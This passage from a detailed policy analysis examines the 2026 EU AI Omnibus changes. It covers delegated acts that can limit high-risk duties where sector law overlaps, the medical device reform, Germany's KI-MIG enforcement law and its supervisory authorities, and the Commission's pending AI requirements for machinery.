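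3. The sector law has a requirement that protects health, safety or fundamental rights at least as well as that duty does.
4. The limit does not reduce the AI Act's overall level of protection.
5. The Commission adopts a delegated act that specifies the AI systems, the duties, the conditions and how far the limit goes.
6. Neither Parliament nor the Council objects within three months. Either of them can extend the period by another three.

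The duty applies in full until a delegated act is in force, so manufacturers do not get the automatic relief that Germany proposed in February.

The maker of software that looks for cancer in tissue images, for example, already runs a quality management system under medical device law. The Commission might conclude that this system does most of what Article 17 requires and limit the article to whatever is missing, such as procedures for managing training data. Limiting Article 10, which covers the data themselves, would be much harder because the Commission would have to point to a device rule that protects patients equally well. The law does not specify whether a "limit" can suspend a duty completely, but the words "where and to the extent that" suggest it can if the sector rule covers the whole duty.

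The adopted law provides for delegated acts, which Parliament can veto, but several reports describe this mechanism as using implementing acts. Digital Watch's *EU reaches provisional deal on targeted AI Act changes* and the law firm Lewis Silkin both did so, which fairly reflected the May announcement. The Council's statement on the final vote, reproduced in *Artificial Intelligence* on the website of the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), still uses the term.

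The same statement describes the mechanism as applying where sector law has "similar AI-specific requirements", but Article 2(13) does not require the sector rule to mention AI. If it did, the Commission would have almost nothing to limit, since TÜV AI.Lab had found AI-specific requirements in only one of the original twelve laws.

The Commission must adopt its delegated acts by 2 August 2027. If it adopted them on that date, the objection period would end in early November 2027, or in early February 2028 with an extension. Manufacturers would then have at least six months before the duties start.

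### Whether the new power allows deregulation

The consumer organisation BEUC welcomed the decision to keep medical devices and toys in the Act. But in *AI Omnibus risks creating dangerous regulatory loopholes and weakening consumer protection* (2026), published on the day of the deal, it objected that the EU could later use delegated acts to limit core duties and exempt certain systems, which it said "could risk further deregulation in the future". It repeated the warning in *EU adopts the AI Omnibus* (2026), when the Council adopted the law.

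BEUC is right that the power affects the core of the Act, because the Commission can limit any of the technical requirements without a new law.

The text gives less support to the claim about exempting systems. A delegated act under Article 2(13) cannot change a system's classification or move a sector to Section B. Nor can it alter the duties of hospitals and other users under Article 26, monitoring after sale, serious incident reporting or the bans in Article 5. A limit that lowered protection would be unlawful, and the EU's Court of Justice could annul it.

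The law is weakest on how the Commission will judge whether protection is equal. It sets no method for comparing a rule on clinical testing with a rule on training data, and it does not require an independent assessment. The third condition also mentions health, safety "or" fundamental rights, so a Commission determined to cut duties could argue that a sector rule is enough if it protects health well, even if the AI Act's duty also guards against discrimination. The fourth condition should prevent this because the Act's overall protection includes fundamental rights, although the word "overall" is imprecise.

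The veto offers only moderate protection. Under the EU treaties, Parliament needs a majority of all its members, currently 361 votes, to reject a delegated act, and the Council needs a qualified majority. The ten governments that opposed Germany in April could not block an act on their own. Parliament voted in March to move every sector, so it may not oppose generous limits. Either institution can also revoke the Commission's power to adopt such acts, but existing limits would stay in force.

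BEUC feared that the power in this article would lead to repeated cuts, while the Commission feared that the August 2027 deadline would let it use the power only once. The power lasts five years and renews by default, which favours BEUC's reading. The article therefore permits later limits, though not the lower protection that "deregulation" implies. How strictly the Commission applies the test will not be clear until it adopts its first delegated act.

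### One application for notified bodies

Makers of medical devices had complained that too few notified bodies planned to seek approval under the AI Act. Under the new Article 28(8), a body that wants approval under both the AI Act and a Section A law can make one application and go through one assessment. A body already approved under several Section A laws needs to apply only once under the AI Act, and that approval covers all those sectors. The authority that approves bodies under the sector law normally handles the application.

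The single application is still available only where the sector law provides for one, a condition Germany had wanted to delete. The preamble lists the two medical device laws as examples of where the procedure should be available, but repeats the condition.

A body that checks AI under its sector approval alone must apply for approval under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. According to the preamble, this interim power lasts 18 months from the law's entry into force, so it would end about six months before the high-risk duties begin. The article itself sets a deadline for the application but no end date for the power. If the preamble is right, the interim power mainly helps manufacturers that want their AI assessed early, and a body still waiting for approval in spring 2028 could not check AI at all.

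### The Commission's separate plan for medical devices

On 16 December 2025, four weeks after it presented the AI Omnibus, the European Commission proposed a reform of the two laws on medical devices and in vitro diagnostic devices. Most of the reform has nothing to do with AI. The Council of the EU's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), a progress report of 5 June, traces the proposal to shortages and withdrawals of critical devices under the current rules. The Commission wanted to make certification cheaper and more predictable, and to involve notified bodies in proportion to a device's risk. As with the AI Omnibus, it did not carry out an impact assessment.

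The proposal would also move both device laws to Section B. A new Article 5(8) of the medical device regulation would oblige the Commission to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes detailed rules for devices, according to *Healthcare and Life Sciences* by the law firm Gleiss Lutz. Notified bodies that assess high-risk AI would still have to meet some of the AI Act's criteria.

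| | Machinery today | Medical devices today | Medical devices under the 2025 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place in Annex I | Section B | Section A | Section B |
| Source of the high-risk duties | Machinery law, once the Commission adds them | AI Act, from 2 August 2028 | Device law, if the Commission adds them |
| The Commission's task | Ensure that the relevant requirements "are reflected" | Specify by 2 August 2027 which duties sector law can replace | Take the requirements into account |
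| User's duties under Article 26 | Do not apply | Apply from 2 August 2028 | Would not apply |

Medical devices would therefore get a weaker guarantee than machinery did, even though device law already has fewer rules on AI. Parliament and the Council could remove the difference by copying the machinery wording into the device reform.

After the May deal, Gleiss Lutz added an update concluding that the broad exemption for devices would not take effect. That is correct for the AI Omnibus, but Parliament and the Council continued to discuss the December proposal. MedTech Europe drew the opposite conclusion on the same day and called the device reform the "critical vehicle" for its demand.

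### Device makers, doctors and consumer groups

MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* argues that AI risks in a device are inseparable from the device itself. One example is pathology software for detecting cancer, whose maker must already prove that it works clinically, monitor it after sale and manage its safety throughout its life. The association says a separate procedure for the AI would repeat all this without adding one meaningful check for patients. It makes the same argument about AI in continuous glucose monitors, which people with diabetes wear to track their blood sugar.

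Like DIGITALEUROPE, MedTech Europe overlooks that Article 43(3) merges the two procedures, but its argument about substance is stronger. A clinical study measures whether software finds tumours, which may matter more to a patient than how carefully the maker chose its training images. But a study can miss failures in groups it barely includes. The AI Act can add a meaningful check because it requires the maker to look for such gaps in the data beforehand.

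Doctors' organisations mostly wanted to keep the Act's protection. The *Open Joint Letter on the Digital Omnibus on AI* called for preserving the Act's scope. The Standing Committee of European Doctors (CPME) published a version addressed to the EU's health commissioner. The joint letter cites an earlier letter on medical AI by CPME and the hospital federation HOPE. It also cites official guidance on how the AI Act and the device laws fit together, which already gave manufacturers some help with the overlap.

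In July, the German Medical Association (Bundesärztekammer, 2026) said that if lawmakers went ahead with the move, device law would have to incorporate the AI requirements in full. It rejected the phrase "taken into account" because that would also permit lower requirements. It also wanted Article 5(8) to name human oversight and the related duties of those who use the devices. This is the most specific criticism of the proposal, and lawmakers could meet it by changing the wording. If Tiplu's compliance manager was right that only human oversight was truly new in the AI Act, the move would put at risk the only requirement that device law did not already contain.

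Health Action International, a group that campaigns for access to medicines, made a broader objection when Parliament was considering its position. It warned in *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) that devices in Section B would keep the "high-risk" label but lose any meaningful duties attached to it. The warning applies to the period before the Commission writes new rules. Device law would still require proof of safety and performance during that time, so patients would lose only the AI Act's additional protection. BEUC extended the argument to other consumer goods, such as children's toys and smartwatches, in *Narrowed AI Act scope risks fragmentation and leaves major consumer risks unaddressed*.

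### Where the device reform stands

The governments' health experts were more open to moving medical devices than the AI Omnibus negotiators had been. A month after the May deal, the Council's progress report recorded that "several delegations" supported a single framework for devices with AI. Some wanted to expand the powers the Commission would have to write AI rules for devices. But governments questioned several of the other new powers that the reform would give the Commission, including powers to change requirements by delegated act. They had not agreed on a common position when the health ministers took note of the report in June. Paquiry reported in *EU Council continues work on simplifying rules on medical devices* that Germany wanted better access to innovative products along with patient safety, and that Ireland promised to move quickly once it chaired the Council.

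Oliver Schenk, a German member of the EPP, leads the work in Parliament's public health committee, which adopted its position on 3 December 2026. The committee largely kept the Commission's proposal, according to *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. On the day of the vote, the TÜV-Verband, the association of German testing companies, warned that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Its criticism suggests that the committee kept the move to Section B. The association, whose members earn money from outside checks, had already warned of a "Sektor-Exit" for medical devices in September, in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026).

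Parliament had aimed to vote on its position in early 2027, but Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that it would vote in December. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Neufassung der EU-Medizinprodukteverordnung* (2026) had reported in July that trilogues might start at the end of the year.

Until those talks produce a law, the Commission has to prepare limits under Article 2(13) for devices that may leave Section A before the limits matter. Similarly, notified bodies must apply for AI Act approval by January 2028, but those that check only medical devices may no longer need it if the reform passes as proposed.

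## Germany's own law for enforcing the AI Act

National authorities have to check that companies meet the duties for AI in products, whether those duties come from the AI Act or from sector law. The KI-MIG, in force since 29 July 2026, names the German authorities that enforce the AI Act and sets their procedures and fines. It adds almost no duties for companies, and as a national law it could not have exempted industrial AI from the Act.

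Critics still accused Germany of departing from the EU's approach, but most of their complaints concern choices that the Act leaves to member states. The main exception is the chamber that supervises AI for policing, borders, courts and elections, because there is real doubt about whether the Act allows it.

### What the Act leaves to member states, and why Germany was late

Article 70 of the AI Act gave each member state until 2 August 2025 to name at least one market surveillance authority, which checks AI systems on sale or in use, and at least one notifying authority, which approves and monitors notified bodies. Member states also write the rules on penalties and set up a regulatory sandbox. They may use any number of existing or new agencies.

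According to *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, 21 of the 27 EU governments had not submitted an implementing law a week before the deadline, and 13 had not announced their authorities. For Germany, the study found only an unofficial draft from before the February 2025 federal election. It attributes the German delay to that early election and the political standstill around it.

The election explains only part of the delay. The new government's digital ministry produced its draft on 12 September 2025, after the deadline had passed, according to Heuking's *German Implementation Act for the AI Regulation (KI-MIG)* (2026). The cabinet took another five months to adopt a bill, on 11 February 2026, according to Gleiss Lutz's *Federal Government draft bill to implement EU Artificial Intelligence Act*. In the meantime the government surveyed the federal states about costs and gave them the new task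 of supervising AI in their own public bodies. The Greens, who had urged the government in October 2025 to act, called the late bill incomprehensible.

### From the cabinet to the statute book

The government sent the bill to the states' chamber, the Bundesrat, on 13 February and marked it as particularly urgent. Merz submitted it to the Bundestag on 9 March (covering letter in Bundesregierung, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689*, 2026). The Bundestag first debated it on 20 March. Three days later its digital committee heard ten experts, including the federal data protection commissioner, Bitkom and the civil society group AlgorithmWatch.

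On 27 March the Bundesrat adopted 18 points of criticism, most of which the government rejected in its reply. Both texts are in Bundesregierung (2026).

The committee approved an amended bill on 10 June. The CDU/CSU and SPD, which had disagreed over the exemption for industry, both voted for it. The far-right AfD and the Greens voted against it, and the Left abstained. The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026) lists these votes. The full Bundestag passed the bill the next day.

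The Bundesrat let the law through in July. *KI-Aufsicht in Deutschland* (Pappelbaum, 2026) reported that an attempt to call the mediation committee, in which the two chambers negotiate changes, had failed. It also described the Bundesrat as consenting to the law, but the published text shows that the law did not need that consent. The Bundesrat could have objected, and the Bundestag could then have overruled it. The law appeared in the federal law gazette on 28 July and took effect the next day, four days short of a year after the EU's deadline.

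In December 2026 the law is in force, but the authorities can enforce only the parts of the Act that already apply, including the bans and the transparency rules. The first high-risk duties, those for Annex III systems, start in December 2027. The government must carry out a first evaluation of the new structure by late January 2028, when the authorities will have enforced the Annex III duties for about eight weeks and will not yet have begun enforcing the product duties. The second evaluation, due by July 2029, should be more informative.

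### Who supervises what

The Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), which also regulates energy and telecommunications networks, is the default authority, but the law assigns several areas to other authorities (Bundesgesetzblatt, *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*, 2026).

| AI system | Supervisor |
|---|---|
| Anything not assigned elsewhere, such as a private company's software for choosing job applicants | Federal Network Agency |
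| AI that is a Section A product, or a safety component of one, such as AI in medical devices, toys and lifts | The authority that already supervises the product, usually a state authority |
| AI directly connected with regulated financial business, such as credit scoring | BaFin, the federal financial regulator, for the firms it supervises |
| High-risk AI for law enforcement, migration and borders, courts and elections | An independent chamber at the Federal Network Agency |
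| AI that public bodies of the states use or supply | Authorities chosen by each state |
| AI that media companies use for journalism or advertising | Authorities chosen by each state |

A bank can therefore have two supervisors. BaFin checks the model that assesses borrowers, and the Federal Network Agency checks the one that ranks job applicants. The chamber's remit is narrower than it appears in the table, because a state police force is a public body of its state and so comes under that state's authority. The chamber also may not review whether the police met the legal conditions for using a system in a particular case.

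For products, the government kept the authorities that companies already knew, so a maker of infusion pumps deals with the same authority under medical device law and the AI Act. The government argued that nobody can assess the risk of an AI system separately from the product it is built into. MedTech Europe made the same argument for taking devices out of Section A. The KI-MIG, however, only spares companies a second supervisor, and they must still meet the requirements of both laws.

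Likewise, the authorities that approve notified bodies under a Section A law also approve them under the AI Act. In its paper *KI-MIG*, the TÜV-Verband, the testing industry's association, welcomed the new structure but wanted Germany to build up its surveillance and approval procedures quickly. The association's members need those approvals before they can check AI under the Act.

The Federal Network Agency receives complaints about any AI system and forwards them to the responsible authority. It also runs a coordination and competence centre that provides expertise to other authorities and works towards a consistent interpretation of the Act. The centre can advise state authorities but cannot give them orders.

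### Which authority oversees AI in machines

When the cabinet adopted the bill in February 2026, machinery was still in Section A, so the existing machinery authorities would have enforced the AI Act for machines. The committee adapted the bill to the AI Omnibus on 10 June, six days before the European Parliament voted on the Omnibus.

Since machinery moved to Section B, the KI-MIG no longer gives the machinery authorities any tasks under the AI Act. They still supervise AI with a safety role in machines, but under machinery law. The committee made sure that the competence centre can still support them in complex decisions about AI in machines, and that the Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health provides specialist knowledge. It expected the authorities to need this help once the Commission had added AI requirements to machinery law.

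A machine builder will therefore usually meet the same inspectors as under the original plan, applying a different law.

A company's AI systems can fall under different authorities. If a forklift maker sells an AI emergency brake and software that scores drivers, the machinery authority supervises the brake and the Federal Network Agency supervises the software. This split predates the transfer, because the government's explanation of the bill had already limited the product authorities to AI that is itself a product or a safety component. The promised "One-Stop-Shop" therefore covers the forklift's safety but not everything its maker sells.

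### Test environments and advice

The Federal Network Agency must set up at least one sandbox by the EU's deadline of 2 August 2027. The AI Act gives priority to small firms and start-ups, and the KI-MIG extends this to research institutes, universities and their spin-offs, provided they meet the admission criteria and their projects are close to practical use. State authorities may run their own sandboxes but have to pay for them.

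The Bundesrat doubted that the national sandbox would be much use without computing infrastructure for training and testing. The government replied that it had budgeted for what the agency needed. The Bundesrat also worried that a company might deal with one authority in the sandbox and another afterwards, although results from the sandbox can affect the later conformity assessment. The government confirmed that the usual authority would take over after the sandbox and relied on the two authorities to cooperate.

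Companies can also test high-risk systems in real conditions outside a sandbox. They submit a plan to the responsible authority, and if they hear nothing within 30 days, the plan counts as approved. This procedure covers Annex III uses and Section A products, but not safety AI in machines. Testing that requires a separate national framework under Article 60a, and the KI-MIG does not include one.

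Small firms get guidance and training from the agency, but the law does not entitle them to a ruling on their own product. Only public bodies can ask the agency whether a system counts as AI or, for Annex III uses, as high-risk, and the ministry responsible for them must cover the cost. The agency must publish the main reasons for its advice, so companies with similar systems can learn from it. A machine builder unsure whether its maintenance software is a safety component must rely on general guidance. The Bundestag also asked the agency to develop performance indicators for its advice.

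### Fines and staff

The AI Act itself caps the largest fines at €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover for banned practices, and at €15 million or 3 per cent for breaches of most high-risk duties. Under the KI-MIG, Germany's general ceiling on administrative fines does not apply, and an authority can fine a company without first showing that a manager committed the offence. Prosecutors can drop a case only if the authority that imposed the fine agrees.

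The KI-MIG adds fines of up to €50,000 for lesser breaches, such as withholding documents from an authority, skipping a required fundamental rights impact assessment or failing to explain an AI-assisted decision to the person affected. Authorities cannot fine public bodies at all.

The budget committee's final figures are in the report by Schäfer, Hoppermann and colleagues (2026), in *Bericht des Haushaltsausschusses*.

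| Body | New posts | Extra cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Network Agency | 45 | About €6.6 million for staff and overheads, plus €6.5 million for IT, the sandbox and other running costs |
| Federal Office for Information Security | 13 | About €2.5 million |
| Central Office for Information Technology in the Security Sector | 8 | About €1.5 million |
| Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health | 5 | About €1 million |
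| Federal data protection commissioner | Not given | About €1 million |
| States and municipalities | Not given | €33.1 million |

The committee separately estimates total administrative costs at about €49.4 million a year, two-thirds of it for the states and municipalities. The AfD called the structure a bureaucratic monster, spread over six federal and 16 state authorities. The Greens thought the supervisors had too little money and staff. The Federal Network Agency does look thinly staffed for the start of the high-risk duties, with 45 posts for its own supervision, the complaints office, the competence centre, the sandbox and the chamber. However, the law requires the government to ask the authorities about resources in its second evaluation.

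### Objections from the states and industry

The Bundesrat wanted the Federal Network Agency to supervise AI in products too. It feared that state authorities would interpret the Act differently, examine the same systems several times and compete for scarce specialists. Merz and the heads of the state governments had agreed in December 2025 to pool work on the AI Act. The government replied that the existing authorities knew the products and that industry had asked to keep these authorities.

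The states had the better case on AI in their own administrations. Their tax offices share software that one state develops for all of them, so up to 16 authorities could assess the same program. The Bundesrat proposed that one assessment should count everywhere, and that states should be able to hand supervision to the federal level by treaty. The Bundesregierung promised to examine both ideas, but had serious constitutional doubts about a federal agency supervising the states' public bodies. Neither idea is in the final law.

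The government put the states' one-off costs at €28,000, which the Bundesrat considered unrealistic because the states had had too little time to produce reliable estimates. The government answered that the states it surveyed accounted for 76.5 per cent of all state market surveillance. This broad coverage does not make the individual estimates reliable, especially since most states had never performed the task. The government also refused to reimburse the states, because under the constitution each level of government pays for its own tasks.

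Industry was more satisfied. Bitkom's *Deutsche Umsetzung des AI Acts kommt* (2026) welcomed the legal certainty and the central role of the Federal Network Agency. The internet industry association eco (2026) praised Germany for implementing the EU rules unchanged but criticised the competence centre's lack of power to issue instructions. The government had already told the states that the constitution forbids this kind of mixed federal and state administration. The Bundestag added a joint committee of federal and state authorities, which can discuss individual cases but not decide them.

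### Where Germany departs from the EU approach

The complaints about divergence mix three things: breaches of the AI Act, choices the Act allows, and points on which Germany simply follows it.

| Complaint or German rule | What the AI Act provides | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Germany named its authorities in July 2026 | Deadline of 2 August 2025 | A breach, now ended |
| Many authorities share the work | At least one of each kind, no maximum | Allowed |
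| Product authorities supervise AI in Section A products | This is the default; a state may choose another authority if it ensures coordination | Follows the Act |
| Product authorities also enforce the bans and transparency rules for those products | Left to member states | Allowed |
| BaFin supervises only AI "directly" connected with financial business | The same condition | Follows the Act |
| Public bodies pay no fines | Member states decide | Allowed |
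| The chamber consists of the Federal Network Agency's leaders | Data protection authorities, or a body that meets the same conditions of independence | Disputed |

The Bundesrat argued that a fragmented structure conflicts with the EU's aim of applying the Act uniformly. That is a fair objection to the policy, but it does not show a breach. Germany's structure is also not unusual. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that most of the 14 national plans it could examine spread market surveillance across several existing bodies.

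The dispute about the chamber is more serious. For AI in law enforcement, migration, courts and elections, Article 74(8) of the AI Act lets member states name either data protection authorities or another body that satisfies Articles 41 to 44 of the EU's directive on data protection in law enforcement. Germany chose the second option. The chamber's members are the president and vice-presidents of the Federal Network Agency.

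The Bundesrat warned that this might break EU law and lead to infringement proceedings, and asked the government to consider involving data protection authorities. The Left objected that the same people would run the agency and the chamber, and the Greens wanted to place the chamber in an independent body. The government answered that it had examined the question thoroughly and that the chamber met the directive's conditions because it was completely independent.

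The text partly supports the government. The chamber may not take instructions from anyone, and agency staff answer only to its members while they work for it. But the directive also requires an authority to choose its own staff and have a separate public budget, and the KI-MIG only lets the chamber use the agency's staff and money. For the rest of their work on AI, the chamber's members run the agency, which the digital ministry supervises. The EU's Court of Justice could settle whether this is independent enough only if the Commission brought a case.

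A clause on tax authorities raises a similar doubt. If the Federal Network Agency suspects that a federal tax authority's AI breaks the AI Act, it needs the finance ministry's agreement before it can intervene. If the two do not agree by a deadline the agency sets, the ministry takes over the case. The ministry would then supervise its own branch of government, which is hard to reconcile with the Act's requirement that authorities act independently and impartially.

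The parties also disagreed about the role of data protection authorities outside the chamber. The Greens proposed a motion for them to issue binding guidelines for other supervisors and oversee the use of sensitive data for detecting bias, but the coalition and the AfD rejected it. Under the final law, AI supervisors must involve data protection authorities in issues that fall within those authorities' remit, and the authorities assess the use of personal data in the sandbox. They also keep their powers over any company that trains AI on personal data, because data protection law still applies in full.

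## Writing the replacement rules for machinery, July to December 2026

The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, giving the Commission about two years to add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation. The Commission does not appear to have published a draft by early December. Trade unions warned in August that workers would lack proper safeguards until those requirements were in place. Machine builders were more concerned about the Machinery Regulation itself, which applies from 20 January 2027.

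### The timetable for the delegated act

The new requirements must apply by 2 August 2028, but the Commission has to finish them earlier because Parliament and the Council then have two months to object. An act adopted after early June 2028 could miss the deadline even if neither objects. Before adopting an act, the Commission consults experts from the member states and normally publishes its draft for four weeks of comments.

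Manufacturers need the text much sooner. DIGITALEUROPE estimated that they take at least a year to build a new standard into their products. On that estimate, they would need a machinery standard on AI by August 2027, and its writers would first have to know what the delegated act requires. The AI Act's own standards have taken far longer than this schedule would allow. Many manufacturers will probably still be relying on those standards in August 2028, as the amending law allows.

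Much of the preparation is likely to go through the Commission Expert Group on Machinery, which IBF Solutions describes as an informal, permanent advisory body that helps the Commission draft delegated acts. Its members include governments, industry associations, standards organisations and notified bodies. ETUI, the trade unions' research institute, also takes part, so unions can comment on a draft before the Commission adopts it.

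The group met on 27 April 2026, the day before the talks on the AI Omnibus failed. Machinery was still in Section A then, so the draft minutes, the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), do not cover the delegated act. They give 22 October as the tentative date of the next meeting, which would have been the first since the mandate took effect. Ståhl and Romani wrote in their August article that the Commission had "launched a proposal" to amend the Machinery Regulation, but they cited no document or date and may have meant only the mandate.

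### Standards and guidance for January 2027

The April minutes give more detail on the existing machinery rules, to which the new AI requirements will be added. About 800 harmonised standards supported the old machinery directive, and experts had nearly finished checking around 670 of them against the new regulation. If a standard does not cover a new requirement, the Commission intends to cite it with a restriction, so that manufacturers can still rely on it for the requirements it does cover.

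CECE's *Machinery Expert Group (MEG)* (2026), an account of the meeting by the association of construction machine makers, adds that the check looked only at new or updated requirements, including those on AI-based safety functions and autonomous behaviour. The Commission expected to cite the first standards under the new regulation in the third quarter of 2026.

A restriction can be expensive for a manufacturer. If the standard for a machine in Part B of the regulation's Annex I has a gap on AI that no other standard fills, the manufacturer can no longer do its own assessment and needs a notified body to do it.

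Certificates issued under the old directive remain valid until they expire, but the machines they cover must still meet new requirements. According to the European Commission, a manufacturer can add a supplementary certificate covering AI safety, cybersecurity or both.

Work on cybersecurity was further along than work on AI. CEN and CENELEC had completed the public enquiry on a draft standard, EN 50742, and aimed to publish it in October 2026. They reported no equivalent for AI at the meeting, and participants noted that guidance on AI was still pending.

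That guidance is supposed to come in a guide to the Machinery Regulation, which an editorial group is writing with the help of five subgroups. The guide, which will cover AI among other topics, will not be binding, but it could influence which systems inspectors and notified bodies treat as "self-evolving". The group considered publication urgent enough to propose approving drafts in writing (Machinery Regulation Editorial Group, 2026).

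On 27 November the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness from the organisations that develop standards under the AI Act, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). This matters for machinery because manufacturers may use those standards until machinery law has its own. A union or small manufacturer that cannot follow the drafting has little chance to influence the technical detail.

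### The trade unions' criticism

In an article for the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), Ståhl and Romani objected that the Machinery Regulation "contains no equivalent AI-specific obligations" and that the AI Act's safeguards would remain in a "regulatory lay-by" until August 2028. Nobody yet knew how completely the Commission would carry over those safeguards. Ståhl and Romani wanted the Commission to act well before the deadline and to publish a timetable with milestones and an account of what would happen to each safeguard.

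The August article's claim that the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent obligations is too broad, because the regulation has its own rules on self-learning machines, including a compulsory outside check. By December 2025 the ETUC itself had opposed an industry request to postpone "cybersecurity and AI provisions of the Machinery Regulation", and at that time it considered the rules on self-evolving AI clear and sufficient. The two positions are compatible only if the August claim was about the AI Act's duties on training data, bias and quality management, which machinery law lacks or covers less fully.

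How much protection workers lose before August 2028 depends on what the new law is compared with. The table shows which laws apply to AI with a safety role in a newly sold machine.

| Period | Original AI Act | Amended AI Act if machinery had stayed in Section A | Law as adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until 19 January 2027 | 2006 machinery directive | 2006 machinery directive | 2006 machinery directive |
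| 20 January to 1 August 2027 | Machinery Regulation | Machinery Regulation | Machinery Regulation |
| 2 August 2027 to 1 August 2028 | Machinery Regulation and AI Act | Machinery Regulation | Machinery Regulation |
| From 2 August 2028 | Machinery Regulation and AI Act | Machinery Regulation and AI Act | Machinery Regulation, including AI requirements if the Commission has added them |

The "two-year limbo" in the article's summary is therefore misleading. During the first year, the AI Act's high-risk duties would not have applied to machines under any version of the law. Workers do lose a year of protection compared with the original Act, but that loss comes from the postponement, which also affects toys, lifts and medical devices.

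The transfer creates a different risk. If the delegated act is late, the rules would apply to lifts but not to machines once the postponement ends. The unions' request for milestones addresses this risk well, because the amending law sets a final date but no intermediate ones.

They also asked for a guarantee that the Commission would not weaken the safeguards. The mandate already partly provides one. In Northern Ireland, which still follows many EU product rules, the Department for the Economy (2026) read it as covering the AI Act's key obligations for high-risk systems. But the word "relevant" in the mandate could still let the Commission weaken a duty on training data when carrying it over.

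### What standards can and cannot do

Ståhl and Romani accepted that AI Act standards would give manufacturers some continuity. They objected that a standard can explain how to meet a legal requirement but cannot create a protection the law does not guarantee.

This is correct because makers do not have to use harmonised standards. For example, an AI Act standard might describe how to check whether training images include enough people who are crouching or carrying boxes. A forklift maker could follow it in 2027, but machinery law has no specific requirement on training data until the delegated act applies, so an inspector could not fault a competitor merely for ignoring the standard.

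The competitor would still have to make the forklift safe, and an inspector who found that the brake regularly failed to engage for crouching workers could act on that finding. The missing duty concerns what the maker must do beforehand to find such faults, which are hard to see until the system meets an unusual case.

### Whether the definition of a safety component is shrinking

Finally, the unions warned that a further narrowing of "safety component" could remove critical systems such as AI-supported braking from the high-risk class. ERTICO, an intelligent transport association that welcomed the amending law, also describes the 2026 definition as narrower than the old one.

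A brake meant to prevent collisions still falls within the new definition because its purpose is to reduce a risk to people, and it would also qualify because of the consequences if it failed. The Commission cannot change the definition by delegated act, so Parliament and the Council would have to amend the AI Act again to exclude the brake. The warning is therefore weaker than the one about the deadline.

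The Commission can change the Machinery Regulation's list of hazardous categories by delegated act. The list helps decide which AI in machines is high-risk, so a change could have the effect the unions fear with less publicity. The Commission has ordered a study of accidents with high-risk machinery, which may lead to changes. At the April meeting, stakeholders argued that if the Commission adds categories, it should also consider removing existing ones.

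The study might also lead to a longer list. Its data come mainly from accidents at work, but participants complained that national figures were inconsistent and often did not show whether the machine was at fault. Such data will be of little use for assessing AI, because few machines with self-learning safety functions have been in use long enough to appear in accident statistics. The contractor was due to present its results at the group's next meeting.

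### The machine builders' view

To manufacturers, 2027 still looks like a year with rules, because they have to move to a new regulation while the guide is unfinished and some standards have gaps.

Their complaints predate the amending law. By November 2025, the *Joint industry position cybersecurity AI related provisions* had questioned what counted as an AI system under the two categories for self-evolving safety components. It also raised the concern that authorities would interpret the machinery rules differently because the rules had to fit both the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act. A maker that trains a model once and then freezes it has good reason to ask what counts as an AI system, since the answer may decide whether it needs a notified body.

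According to the ETUC, several industry associations also asked the expert group to postpone the outside check on these AI components until at least 24 months after the guide had clarified the topic. The guide was still unfinished in late April 2026, so this would have delayed the start of the check from January 2027 to late April 2028 at the earliest.

This request is hard to reconcile with VDMA's argument that machinery can safely leave the AI Act because machinery law already covers AI. If that is the reason for the transfer, the EU should not also suspend the main check in machinery law. Had it done so, the unions could fairly have called the result "limbo", because a maker could have sold a self-learning safety system from January 2027 until spring 2028 without any compulsory outside assessment.

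In April the Commission said it foresaw no postponement of the related cybersecurity rules and preferred to have a standard ready in time, although a manufacturers' representative suggested preparing a "Plan B". That spring, CECE (2026) reported that it and other associations were still seeking changes to the Machinery Regulation's transitional period through a separate package, Omnibus IV. In August EUROGIP still gave 20 January 2027 as the regulation's starting date.

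Business groups also saw advantages in the new arrangement. *Handlungshilfe zum Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a guide from the Bavarian employers' association vbw, explains that machine builders will find more of their AI and product-safety requirements together in machinery law.

### Whether the exemption is being widened

The medical device reform is the most advanced attempt to move another product law out of Section A, but it began before Merz's speech in Hannover and does not depend on any new German demand.

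The digital fitness check, the Commission's review of the EU's digital laws, could lead to a broader change, but it can only recommend amendments. Its public consultation closed almost two months before negotiators agreed to move machinery, so respondents had no experience of the transfer to draw on. There will be no evidence on whether sector rules work better for AI until the Commission has written those rules and companies have applied them.

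On 30 November the Commission's special envoy, Jim Hagemann Snabe, who became chairman of Siemens's supervisory board in 2018, gave Commission President Ursula von der Leyen a blueprint for industrial AI. The News International's *EU unveils ‘industrial AI blueprint’ to lead global race* (2026) describes it as a non-binding roadmap. The blueprint aims to speed up the use of AI in key sectors by 2030 and to cut the time from research to practical use from years to months.

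*Στη φον ντερ Λάιεν η έκθεση για τον μετασχηματισμό οικονομίας και κοινωνίας* (Gaveas, 2026) counts ten measures and six priority sectors, along with proposals to reform taxation and the welfare state. One aim is to raise Europe's share of the world's computing capacity to 15 per cent by 2030, according to EUbusiness' *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth* (2026), which lists health, manufacturing and robotics among the sectors. These main proposals concern investment and adoption. A manufacturer without enough computing power would gain little from another change to Annex I.

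Snabe thinks Europe has 12 to 18 months to catch up with the United States and China, according to Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026). Counted from the end of November, that period ends between late 2027 and late May 2028. The high-risk duties for products begin only in August 2028, so lifting them for more sectors would not remove any duty that applies during that period, though it might encourage companies that are already planning for 2028. However, the duties for Annex III uses, such as software that evaluates workers, begin within that period, in December 2027.

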